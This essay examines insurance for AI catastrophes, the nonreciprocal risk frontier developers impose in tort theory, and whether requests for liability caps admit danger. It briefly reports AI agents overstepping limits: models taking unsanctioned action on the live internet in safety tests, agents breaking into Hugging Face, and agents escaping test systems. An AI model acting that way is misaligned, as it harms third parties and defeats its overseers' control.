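People call AI catastrophes uninsurable partly because a private insurer would have to rely largely on experts' guesses to cover them. Many customers might also claim at once, the losses might exceed all the money insurers have, or nobody might survive to collect. These problems have different remedies, and they imply different things about how dangerous AI is.

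### The nine criteria

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI and found the worst problems in three: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much more the customer knows than the insurer. It calls its ratings inherently subjective. Generative AI is too broad a category for a single answer, so the table applies the criteria to four separate harms and gives each rough ratings.

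| Criterion | Chatbot injures a user | AI agents attack many firms | AI-assisted pandemic | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The largest possible loss is manageable | Met | Partly | Not met | Not met |
| The average loss is predictable | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met |
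| The insurer knows enough about the customer | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| A sufficient premium is affordable | Met | Partly | Not met | Not met |
| The insurer can offer useful limits | Met | Partly | Not met | Not met |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Met | Met | Met | Irrelevant |
| Cover is legal | Met | Met | Met | Irrelevant |

For insurance purposes, a loss is random if the customer neither intends it nor can predict when it will happen. Theft qualifies even though the thief acts on purpose. A pandemic that a terrorist started with a model's help would also be random to the model's developer. But attackers adapt to defenses, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

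The four harms differ most in their largest possible loss. Trout and colleagues think wrongful-death suits over chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. An insurer can pay that, but the risk is harder to insure if one flaw injures thousands of users. An attack by AI agents on thousands of firms might cost tens of billions, about as much as the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost the United States. Covid-19 cost the country roughly $20 trillion.

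Average losses are difficult to predict because AI claims vary so widely in size. CSIS notes that claims range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range somewhat overstates the problem, since an insurer can price bad customer service and copyright infringement separately. Deaths linked to chatbots may eventually produce a much narrower range of awards.

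Consumer lawsuits over AI may become frequent enough for insurers to price. Consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against US businesses in 2025, according to an estimate that CSIS cites. There are only a few examples of AI agents hacking companies, and none of an AI-assisted pandemic. Nobody could ever estimate the frequency of human extinction from past cases.

Developers know far more about their models than insurers do. This creates moral hazard and also adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy insurance. The problem is worst for the most capable models, because developers restrict access to some of them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

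Premiums and coverage limits depend mostly on how large and predictable the losses are. A developer can buy useful cover for individual injuries, and insurers could pay part of the cost of a large cyberattack, but only a tiny share of the cost of a pandemic. Public policy and law are smaller obstacles. Insurers generally cannot cover harm a customer intends, and many states forbid cover for punitive damages, but neither rule prevents a developer from insuring against ordinary compensation for an accident.

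*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a shorter list of six criteria, including that losses are independent of one another. The risk of a chatbot making false statements meets all six, but the risk of a failure in a model that many businesses share does not meet the criteria for independence, largest possible loss and price.

### Four meanings of "uninsurable"

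The criteria point to four different reasons why a risk may have no private insurance.

| Why there is no cover | Example | What would cure it | How a state backstop could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers lack data on losses | AI agents that handle a company's payments | Incident reports, testing, and experience with small policies | It limits insurers' losses while they learn |
| Losses happen together | One model's flaw harms thousands of firms | Less reliance on one model, or narrower policies | The state can borrow after a disaster and recover the money over decades |
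| Losses exceed insurers' capital | AI-assisted pandemic | More capital, or cover for only part of the loss | The state can tax and borrow far more than insurers can raise |
| Money cannot compensate the loss, or nobody is left to claim | Human extinction | Nothing except prevention | It cannot |

Missing data is the easiest of these to fix. Insurers can start with small policies and raise the limits as claims arrive. They can also learn from tests before anyone is harmed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. That figure doesn't measure how often agents will cause damage in ordinary use, but it gives insurers a starting point. A backstop would let insurers sell policies before they understood the risk well, because it would limit their losses if they misjudged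 it.

Correlation can make insurance unaffordable even if the insurer knows the risk exactly. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of a $10 million claim, so expected claims are $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 21 firms claiming in a year is below one in a thousand, so the insurer is fairly safe with $210 million available. If the firms all depend on one model and one flaw would harm them all, the insurer needs $10 billion.

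Investors supply whatever the premiums don't, and they want to be paid for the risk. Suppose they want an average return of 10% a year. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, total premiums are

*P* = *E* + 0.1 × (*M* − *P*),

where *E* is expected claims and *M* is the money the insurer must have available. If the claims are independent, *P* is $110 million, or $110,000 per firm. If they all arrive together, *P* is $1 billion, or $1 million per firm. The expected loss is $100,000 per firm in both cases. Few firms would pay $1 million a year for $10 million of cover, so the market might disappear even though the average danger was the same.

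A government can borrow the $10 billion after the disaster and recover it slowly instead of keeping it ready, which makes the cover much cheaper to provide. Firms can reduce the correlation between their losses by using models from several developers. Insurers can cover mistakes in how a business uses a model while excluding failures of the underlying model, which keeps the rest of the policy affordable but leaves the shared failure uninsured.

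Other losses are too large for private insurers even if customers would pay the premium. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI disasters costing less than about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. Governments can cover much larger losses, but they have limits too. A backstop capped at $100 billion would pay 0.5% of a $20 trillion loss, which is about two-thirds of what the US economy produces in a year.

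A risk of death can be insured because money can still help the survivors. Life insurance can pay the rent for children who lose a parent, even though it cannot replace the parent. Human extinction is uninsurable because it would leave no beneficiaries, insurers, courts or treasuries. Charging developers a fee in advance, as Trout proposes, could still make them more careful, but the fee would work as a tax because it could never lead to a payout.

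Insurance might reduce the risk of extinction indirectly if it covered smaller risks correlated with it, as Trout and colleagues suggest. An insurer that had to pay whenever an agent escaped from a test system would want the developer to prevent escapes, and better containment might also make a much worse loss of control less likely. As with Weil's punitive damages, this approach depends on choosing smaller accidents that have the same causes as the catastrophe.

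### Insurance for businesses that use AI

Most of the recent news about insurers retreating from AI concerns businesses that use it, such as hospitals, shops and law firms. Their ordinary liability policies mostly didn't mention AI, so they could cover AI accidents by default. Since January 1, 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that drafts policy wording. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

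- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

These forms are optional. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. It names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W. R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax among the insurers filing. Berkley drafted its own exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation that AI was used might be enough for Berkley to refuse a claim.

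Insurers can have permission to exclude AI without doing so. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings are probably a prelude to wider use. But *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) cites RAND's September finding that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. ISO is also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which it confirmed 11 days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

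CSIS illustrates insurers' retreat from AI risks with a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. The table is weak evidence of a recent change because the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon, which predates the new exclusions. Many of the combinations are also ones nobody would expect to be covered, such as a product recall under employment insurance.

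Some brokers and insurers are resisting broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI often changes an existing risk and cannot be separated from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, but the argument is a good one. If a tired doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool that was using an outdated patient record, an AI exclusion could lead to a long dispute over what caused the injury.

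Doyle also said there had been very few AI claims so far. But in a 2026 Gallagher survey, reported in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI-related losses. Both could be true if most of the losses were too small to claim for.

Several insurers now explicitly cover AI risks. CFC added AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley has confirmed that its cyber and technology policies cover AI-driven attacks. Specialists sell separate policies. Armilla covers AI errors and underperformance, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million for failures by AI agents and ties the cover to an audit. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance that pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard.

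These products suggest that many everyday AI risks are insurable. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the pairings that public materials addressed, about 53% were described as covered, 27% were unclear and 20% were excluded. The researchers relied largely on marketing and public filings, so they treat 53% as an upper bound on what the policies would cover. They found no product that covered the combined losses of many businesses when one model fails.

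### Insurance for the companies that build it

A hospital whose policy excludes AI may be able to buy $25 million of specialist cover, which could be enough, but a frontier developer might need billions.

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS. At $10 million per death, that would run out after 30 deaths. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large as OpenAI's cover, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide the models.

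Insurers set low limits on cover for AI developers because they know little about the risk and fear many claims at once. They have the money to offer more, since a single large company can buy billions of dollars of property insurance. Trout expects that compulsory cover for catastrophes would be expensive, but that the major developers could afford it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, but any loss it keeps still falls on its owner. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive, victims might have a more reliable source of payment, but OpenAI would not have transferred the risk to anyone else.

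Developers also transfer risk through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A clinic that paid $200,000 in that period could recover no more than that under the contract for most failures. An injured patient who never agreed to those terms could still sue OpenAI for negligence, the kind of claim that liability caps and safe harbors would restrict.

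### Does missing insurance prove that AI is too dangerous?

Insurers' refusal to cover a very large loss is weak evidence of how likely the loss is, so it doesn't show that the activity is too dangerous to allow. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 100, but $10 million if it is 1 in 100,000. No private insurer could pay $1 trillion, so insurers would refuse full cover in both cases.

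Insurance cover can disappear quickly without a matching change in the danger. US insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 11, 2001, though the threat to an ordinary office building cannot have changed that much. They had learned that one attack could cost them tens of billions of dollars, and they no longer trusted their estimates.

The availability of flood insurance depends heavily on how a country organizes the market. US private insurers largely stopped covering homes against floods after the Mississippi flood of 1927, and Congress created a federal program in 1968. In Britain, standard home insurance usually includes flooding. A lack of cover does indicate danger for some American homes, because a fair premium on a house that floods every few years would be more than the owner could pay. It is not a reliable sign of danger for homes on higher ground, whose owners may lack cover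 simply because the standard policy excludes floods.

Early aviation is the best example for the view that a lack of insurance signals danger. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London began insuring aircraft in 1911 and stopped the following year after a series of crashes. Flying was extremely dangerous, and the insurers were right to worry. But specialist aviation insurers were in business by the end of the 1920s, and flying later became very safe. Although the refusal was good evidence about the aircraft of 1912, it was a poor guide to whether people should keep developing them.

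Many US insurers excluded viruses from business policies after the 2003 SARS outbreak, so most restaurants that closed in 2020 had no cover for their lost income. The insurers had correctly foreseen that a pandemic would bring claims from everywhere at once. Low demand also contributed to the lack of cover. When Marsh and Munich Re launched pandemic insurance for businesses in 2018, almost nobody bought it.

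The restaurants had not caused the pandemic, just as the owners of office buildings had not caused terrorism. The restaurants' lack of insurance was evidence about an outside threat, not about whether running a restaurant was dangerous. A frontier developer's own product might cause the disaster, so early aviation and nuclear power are closer comparisons, though they support different conclusions. Insurers refused to cover a nuclear accident in full, but the limited cover they sold was enough to pay all the claims from Three Mile Island.

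Some evidence also suggests that the availability of AI insurance doesn't match actual harm. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Incident reports miss a lot, especially gradual failures such as drift, but the mismatch suggests that insurers offer what they can define and price. Nor does the availability of insurance show that an activity is safe. Americans can easily insure their cars, which are involved in roughly 40,000 deaths a year.

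A lack of insurance is some evidence of danger. Insurers' reluctance to offer high limits suggests that they cannot rule out enormous losses, and they have a financial reason to judge this carefully. A refusal to sell a small policy would be more informative. If an insurer offered $50 million of cover to a developer's competitors but, after inspecting the developer's systems, refused to sell it the same policy at any reasonable price, the most likely explanation would be that the insurer had found something wrong. Neither a shortage of capital nor a general lack of data would explain why it treated the developer differently.

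## Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk

Even an exact estimate of how dangerous frontier AI is would not identify who creates the danger and who bears it. Two pilots flying near each other pose about the same risk of collision to each other. A family in a house below could die if either plane fell, but poses no danger to the pilots. The family's risk is nonreciprocal, and some legal theorists think this entitles the family to compensation after a crash even if both pilots flew carefully.

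### Fletcher's principle

George Fletcher, a law professor, argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that victims have a right to payment for injuries from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from any they impose on the injurer. If the risks are roughly equal, each side bears its own losses unless the other was careless.

On this view, a pilot has to pay a homeowner for damage on the ground, but has to pay another pilot for a midair collision only if he flew negligently. Careful drivers owe each other nothing, because each endangers the others about as much as they endanger him. A careless driver endangers others more than that, so he has to pay for the harm he causes. Most people have pets, children or friends who might break something next door, and Fletcher treats these small risks as offsetting each other. A wild animal poses a greater risk than a neighbor's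 cat, so its owner has to pay for any harm it does.

Fletcher used the principle to explain cases that judges had decided on other grounds. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868; the shared name is a coincidence), water from a landowner's new reservoir broke into an old shaft and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The House of Lords held the landowner liable, although only his contractors had been careless. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in a textile district full of mills and dams, where each owner would have put the others at risk of flooding.

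The principle rests on an equal right to security from harm. Its main rival is the cost-benefit reasoning behind the Learned Hand test, under which victims get no compensation if the risk was worth taking for society as a whole. In one of Fletcher's examples, streetcars occasionally jump the tracks because the line lacks safer rails, which would make fares much higher. He asks why the passengers should benefit at the expense of innocent victims, but he would not stop the streetcars. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and compensation after an accident substitutes for the security they lost.

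Fletcher allows two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. Compulsion excused a cab driver from liability for endangering pedestrians when he jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. A frontier developer could hardly plead unavoidable ignorance of a danger it had publicly warned about. Even when the injurer is excused, the victim still has a claim, and Fletcher suggests that victims of nonreciprocal risks might then have priority in a public insurance scheme.

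### Keating and Hansson on fair exchanges of risk

In *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating (2000) made the idea more precise. Risks are fully reciprocal if they are equal in probability and gravity and people impose them for equally good reasons. An ambulance and a street racer might pose the same danger to each other, but the ambulance driver has a much better reason for speeding.

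Keating also explains how a nonreciprocal risk can be acceptable. Gasoline tankers sometimes explode and kill other motorists. Nearly everyone benefits from gasoline deliveries, even in Manhattan, where relatively few people drive, but hardly anyone will ever send a tanker down a highway. Keating considers such a risk reasonable if its potential victims, as a group, are better off in the long run allowing it than forbidding it. But Keating considers it legitimate only if the tanker company pays for explosions even when nobody was at fault. Otherwise, the community would be taking some people's lives and limbs for its own advantage.

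Keating differs from Fletcher in caring more about who gets hurt than about who runs a risk. Two drivers may endanger each other equally for decades and only one may end up in a wheelchair. Keating would therefore spread accident costs even among people whose risks are reciprocal, if insurance is available.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and argues that a greater benefit to somebody else is not enough to override it. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. Venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying, for an expected ten deaths. Sending the repairman minimizes expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him.

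A rule that each risk must benefit the person who bears it would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's car trip does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers. Requiring actual consent would have the same effect, since anyone could veto anyone else's car. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of exchanges of risks and benefits. A person may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while somebody far away lives near the factory that makes what she does buy, and both can be better off overall.

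Hansson does not think it is enough for people at risk to be slightly better off. In a society where one class does all the dangerous work and another gets nearly all the rewards, the workers might still be marginally better off than they would be outside society. He therefore requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means each person at risk. Anyone who wants to impose a risk must justify it to that person, and a net benefit to society is not a sufficient justification. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes the related demand that those who want to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind) bear the burden of showing that the risks are manageable.

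### What nonreciprocal does not mean

A risk can be nonreciprocal without being unconsented, uncompensated, unequal (borne more by some of the people at risk than by others) or large, and each of those can occur without the others. People who object to a risk often call it imposed, unfair or enormous without separating these complaints.

| The only complaint | A case |
|---|---|
| Nonreciprocal | The owners of ten identical farms agree to let a company fly a light drone over all of them. An accident is unlikely, and the company would pay for any damage. The farmers pose no risk to the company. |
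| Unconsented | Every household in a town keeps a similar dog. Nobody asked the neighbors, but a common fund pays for the rare bite. |
| Uncompensated | Friends agree to play softball and to bear the cost of their own bruises. |
| Unequal | In an insured softball club, members who play every week face more risk than those who play once a month, and impose more. |
| Large | Racing drivers in identical cars agree to compete, and an insurer pays for their frequent injuries. |

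A remedy for one of these complaints about AI may leave the others in place. Paying victims, for example, leaves the risk nonreciprocal. The risk of human extinction would be shared unusually equally, since the developers' own employees would die too. That gives the employees a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the risk reciprocal. In Fletcher's example, the pilot would also die in the crash, but the family below would have done nothing to endanger him.

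### Objections to the test

Fletcher acknowledged that whether risks count as reciprocal depends on how broadly one describes the activities. If one man plays baseball in the street and another hunts quail in the woods behind his house, both are sending objects through the air, so one could call their risks reciprocal. He was also unsure whether the risk from crop dusting is reciprocal if only half the community does it.

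The law professor Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, considers this fatal. If one neighbor keeps an ocelot, which pounces from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the sidewalk, both create "risks from above". She sees no principled way to decide whether that is the right category. A developer could likewise classify its activity as relying on dangerous technology, which everybody does.

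The best reply is to compare what each party might do to the other, as Keating's definition suggests, and ignore the labels. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 80 million people. That is an average of 8,000 deaths a year, or 1.6 per employee. US road accidents kill roughly 40,000 people a year, and there are about 240 million drivers, so the average driver accounts for about one death every 6,000 years. Each employee would impose nearly 10,000 times as much risk of death as a driver does. The risks per person would be equal only if the yearly chance of the pandemic were about 1 in 100 million.

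Even then, the risks might differ in what Fletcher calls order. Hansson points out that averages are a good guide to road deaths because there are so many, but not to an event as rare and extreme as a nuclear war.

Hurd also doubts that anyone can compare degrees of risk fairly. On her account, a risk is only a summary of what somebody knows. A bullet that misses was always going to miss, and a person with perfect knowledge would have seen no risk. The comparison therefore depends on whose knowledge one uses. Negligence law has the same problem, because the Learned Hand test also needs a probability. A rough estimate may be enough to judge reciprocity. Two experts who put the yearly chance of the pandemic at 1 in 100 and 1 in a million disagree greatly about the danger, but both should conclude that it is nonreciprocal. Somebody who puts it below 1 in 100 million could reasonably disagree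 with them, and the reciprocity test can't settle that dispute.

Hurd's deepest objection is that a risk by itself may wrong nobody. If a safe hangs over a sidewalk but never falls, and the people who walk under it never find out, it is hard to say what they have lost. If exposure were the wrong, she argues, the law should tax people for the risks they create instead of waiting for an injury. Neighbors would then have to add up the risks from each other's dogs, ponds and tractors. Keating's version mostly avoids this objection because it treats the injury as the main burden. For frontier AI, though, the tax is less absurd than Hurd meant it to seem, because there are few developers to assess. Trout's fee on large training runs would be much like it.

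Fletcher's test also leaves out who benefits. Suppose a remote village hires a helicopter ambulance, run by a charity at no profit, to serve only its own residents. If the helicopter crashes into a villager's barn, the risk was nonreciprocal, but it seems odd to make the charity bear the loss. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, would drop Fletcher's principle altogether, arguing that two considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and how the activity's benefits are distributed.

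Keating and Hansson can accept much of this criticism, since both ask whether people gain from the risks they bear. Replacing Fletcher's principle with Slavny's considerations would not help developers much either, because a developer can avoid the risk by not training the model, while an ordinary person can do almost nothing about it. There is more room to argue about who benefits from AI.

### Who is exposed to frontier AI

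Rival developers come closest to Fletcher's two pilots. If they train similar models with similar care, each endangers the others about equally. This may be true even if they are all careless, because Fletcher allows that negligent drivers might impose reciprocal risks. A laboratory whose computers were damaged by a competitor's agent would therefore have a claim only if the competitor had been unusually careless. Hugging Face has a better claim against OpenAI, because it does not train frontier models that could do similar damage in return.

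Paying users have accepted some of the risks. A customer who asks a chatbot for tax advice knows the answer may be wrong. But canceling the subscription would not protect that customer from a pandemic that somebody else started with the model's help. Subscribers help to pay for training, and those who send agents onto the internet create some risk for others, but much less than the developer does. For catastrophes, subscribers are in nearly the same position as people who have never used AI.

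Those non-users resemble the family under the flight path. They may still benefit, perhaps from a drug that AI helped to discover, much as people in Manhattan benefit from gasoline deliveries. On Keating's account, that benefit could make it reasonable to expose them to the risk, but they would still be owed payment after an accident.

People in countries with no frontier developer are in a weaker position. They cannot vote for the legislators who might regulate the developers, they would find it hard to sue in an American court, and an American backstop might not cover them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life gives states an international obligation to regulate AI. Because that right is part of customary international law, it binds even states that have not signed a treaty containing it. This could give people abroad some protection, but a duty to regulate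 does not commit a government to compensating them.

Future people cannot endanger anyone alive today, so any danger that lasts long enough to reach them is nonreciprocal, and the test does not distinguish AI from nuclear waste. How the test applies to extinction is also unclear, because people who are never born cannot claim compensation, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong them. People born after a smaller disaster could have a complaint, but future generations might also gain the most if AI goes well.

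### Does everyone share the benefits?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case that the people at risk also stand to gain in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine, so in his models even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he stresses in the paper's forum version that the best timing, all things considered, would also depend on other important factors.

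An average gain can still leave some people worse off. Suppose, using made-up numbers rather than Bostrom's, that superintelligence has a 40% chance of killing everyone at once and a 60% chance of adding 30 years to every life. Someone with five years left would go from 5 expected years to 21. Someone with 60 years left would go from 60 to 54. Together they gain ten years, so a calculation of total benefits would favor going ahead, but Hansson's rule would not, because the younger person loses. If success added 100 years instead, both would gain, though Hansson would still ask whether the gains were fairly shared.

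Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. If so, extra years for one person do not simply offset an early death for another. Bostrom could answer that surgery also prevents a death. Much then depends on whether dying of old age is a harm that justifies endangering people who would rather wait.

Some people exposed to the risks of AI do not consent to them. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström survives to 65. Häggström has no comparable influence over Amodei's survival. His refusal can't settle the matter if Hansson is right that actual consent is an impossible standard.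 But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, so the comparison with surgery is weaker without it.

Even if Bostrom is right, his argument justifies only building superintelligence, not leaving the victims of an accident uncompensated. Gasoline is useful too, but the tanker company still has to pay for an explosion.

### Is the exchange between states?

Supporters of rapid development could reply that the relevant risks are the ones countries impose on each other. The United States and China each expose the other to the dangers of their AI, and a country that stopped developing it would still face the danger from its rival. The risk between the two governments may well be roughly reciprocal.

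But two people racing cars down a public street also impose equal risks on each other, and that doesn't make the race fair to pedestrians. An American nurse is connected to the AI race only as a citizen and taxpayer, and a farmer in Kenya has no connection to it. A definition of "participant" broad enough to include them would make almost any risk a government imposes reciprocal.

A developer might instead use the race as an excuse, arguing that it had to build the model because a less careful rival would otherwise have built it first. The cab driver's situation was quite different, because he faced a sudden threat to his own life, whereas developers entered the race voluntarily and knew about the danger. Fletcher observes that, for the same reasons, compulsion rarely excuses people who blast or dust crops. If the excuse succeeded, the victims would still have a claim to public help.

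The race could matter more as a benefit. If American AI protects Americans from a hostile power, that counts toward Hansson's condition that the system work to their advantage. This protection does little for the Kenyan farmer. It also gives a government that wants the race a reason to compensate the people injured by it.

### Who bears the loss under each arrangement

In the earlier example of a $3 billion disaster, a $500 million cap leaves the victims with $2.5 billion of losses, even though they imposed no comparable risk on the developer. A backstop would compensate them with taxpayers' money, so the public as a whole would still bear the loss. Most of those taxpayers faced the same danger as the victims and imposed no comparable risk on the developer either.

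Recovering the money through a levy on all frontier developers comes closer to reciprocity. The other developers would pay for an accident they didn't cause, but they impose similar risks and profit from doing so. Keating favors spreading the cost of accidents across such a group.

Strict liability returns the loss to the responsible developer, but only until its assets run out. Developers might object that it is unfair to make them pay for losses they cannot insure. Keating accepts a version of this objection, but only for people who are equally likely to injure or be injured, such as drivers. If no driver can buy liability insurance, strict liability merely ruins one unlucky driver instead of another. The risk from frontier AI is nonreciprocal because members of the public will never be in a developer's position, so Keating's exception does not cover it even when it is uninsurable.

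Keating notes that even between drivers the exchange of risk is not quite equal, because the victim may die while the injurer risks only bankruptcy. Keating explains in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* that US courts generally compensate relatives for their own losses but award nothing for what life was worth to the person who died. Between 1984 and 1993, the average jury verdict in New York City was over $1 million for a death and over $3 million for an injury.

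Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, objects that under Keating's account of strict liability, people have a duty to pay for harm they cause but no duty to avoid causing it. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, replies that strict liability does more than set a price on harm, because the harm is a conditional wrong. In his earlier work, an injurer commits such a wrong by failing to repair the harm, even if the original conduct was reasonable. Death is difficult to fit into this answer because nobody can repair it.

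Caps, backstops and strict liability all allocate financial losses after harm has occurred, so none can restore reciprocity between a developer and the people its model has killed. Keating concludes that direct regulation should supplement tort law. Where an activity could kill or permanently disable people, he wants regulators to require precautions in advance, including some that would fail a cost-benefit test.

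## Does asking for a limit admit the danger?

If frontier AI exposes the public to an uninsurable, nonreciprocal risk, its victims have a strong claim to payment. In September, Bessent suggested a shortcut to that conclusion by treating the laboratories' wish for a liability shield as an admission of the danger. But he was combining two companies, since Anthropic had warned most loudly but opposed SB 3444, the Illinois shield bill, while OpenAI had backed it. His 10% figure was fairer to Anthropic's leaders than it first appears. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

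### What counts as admitting something

The plainest kind of concession is an express admission, a direct statement that something is true. Amodei makes one in *Policy on the AI Exponential* when he writes that Anthropic already saw in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day produce biological weapons "that could threaten millions".

A request can also depend on an assumption. A tenant who asks the landlord to fix the lock assumes there is a lock. A developer that asks for a cap on its liability for mass-casualty attacks assumes a court might otherwise order it to pay damages for such an attack. The developer need not assume that such an order is likely or would be right.

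People often infer a belief from conduct. A hiker who packs a snakebite kit probably thinks there could be snakes, but he may have packed it because his mother insisted. Other possible explanations like this one make the conduct weaker evidence of the belief.

A person can make a second argument that applies only if their first one is wrong. A lawyer may tell a court that her client never signed the contract and that, if he did, the other side tricked him. US procedure allows this, and people don't take the second claim as an admission that he signed. A developer can likewise argue that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely but that, if one happened, unlimited liability would do more harm than good.

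### The argument and its missing step

The concession argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer seeks a limit on what it would owe after a catastrophe, or asks the state to cover the excess.
2. It would do so only if it expected liability that it could neither bear nor insure.
3. Such liability reflects a real risk to other people.
4. Those people impose no comparable risk on the developer.
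5. So the developer admits that it imposes an uninsurable, nonreciprocal risk on them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if every premise is true. A man who admits that he owns the brown dog at number 12 has not admitted that he owns the dog that bit the mail carrier, even if it is the same dog. Similarly, a developer might expect ruinous lawsuits but think they would be baseless, when in fact they would reflect a real danger.

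There are two ways to repair this argument. One is to show that the developer itself believes the premises about real and nonreciprocal risk. The other is to conclude only that the request is some evidence of the danger, or of the developer's belief in it. The second is more promising, and the question then becomes how much evidence a request provides.

### From nuclear power to AI

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has long made a similar argument against the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents. In *Nuclear Power and Public Policy* (1980), she argued that the cap denied victims due process. In later work, including *What Will Work* (2011), she asked why the industry needed protection from liability if its reactors were as safe as it claimed.

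The act's supporters supplied some of the critics' best evidence. An executive of Westinghouse, which built reactors, told Congress in the 1950s that the company could not risk its financial stability on them. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants if Congress let the act lapse.

Shrader-Frechette's question poses a dilemma that doesn't depend on the industry admitting anything: either a catastrophe is very unlikely, so the cap is worth little and the industry can give it up, or the industry cannot give it up, so the danger must be considerable. But even a very unlikely loss can be large enough to deter lenders. Suppose a utility worth $50 billion faces a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident. Because it can lose no more than it is worth, its expected loss is at most $500,000 a year. It could easily afford that, but a bank may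 still refuse to finance a plant that could bankrupt it. When the Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), it accepted both that the plants probably would not go ahead without the act and that Congress could reasonably regard an accident above the cap as extremely improbable.

This explains why a utility wants a cap, but it gives the neighbors no reason to want one. A family usually owns one house, so it can't spread its risk the way shareholders can by investing in many companies.

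In 1957, the year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the Atomic Energy Commission published a study estimating that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That study is better evidence of what officials feared than any request for a liability limit.

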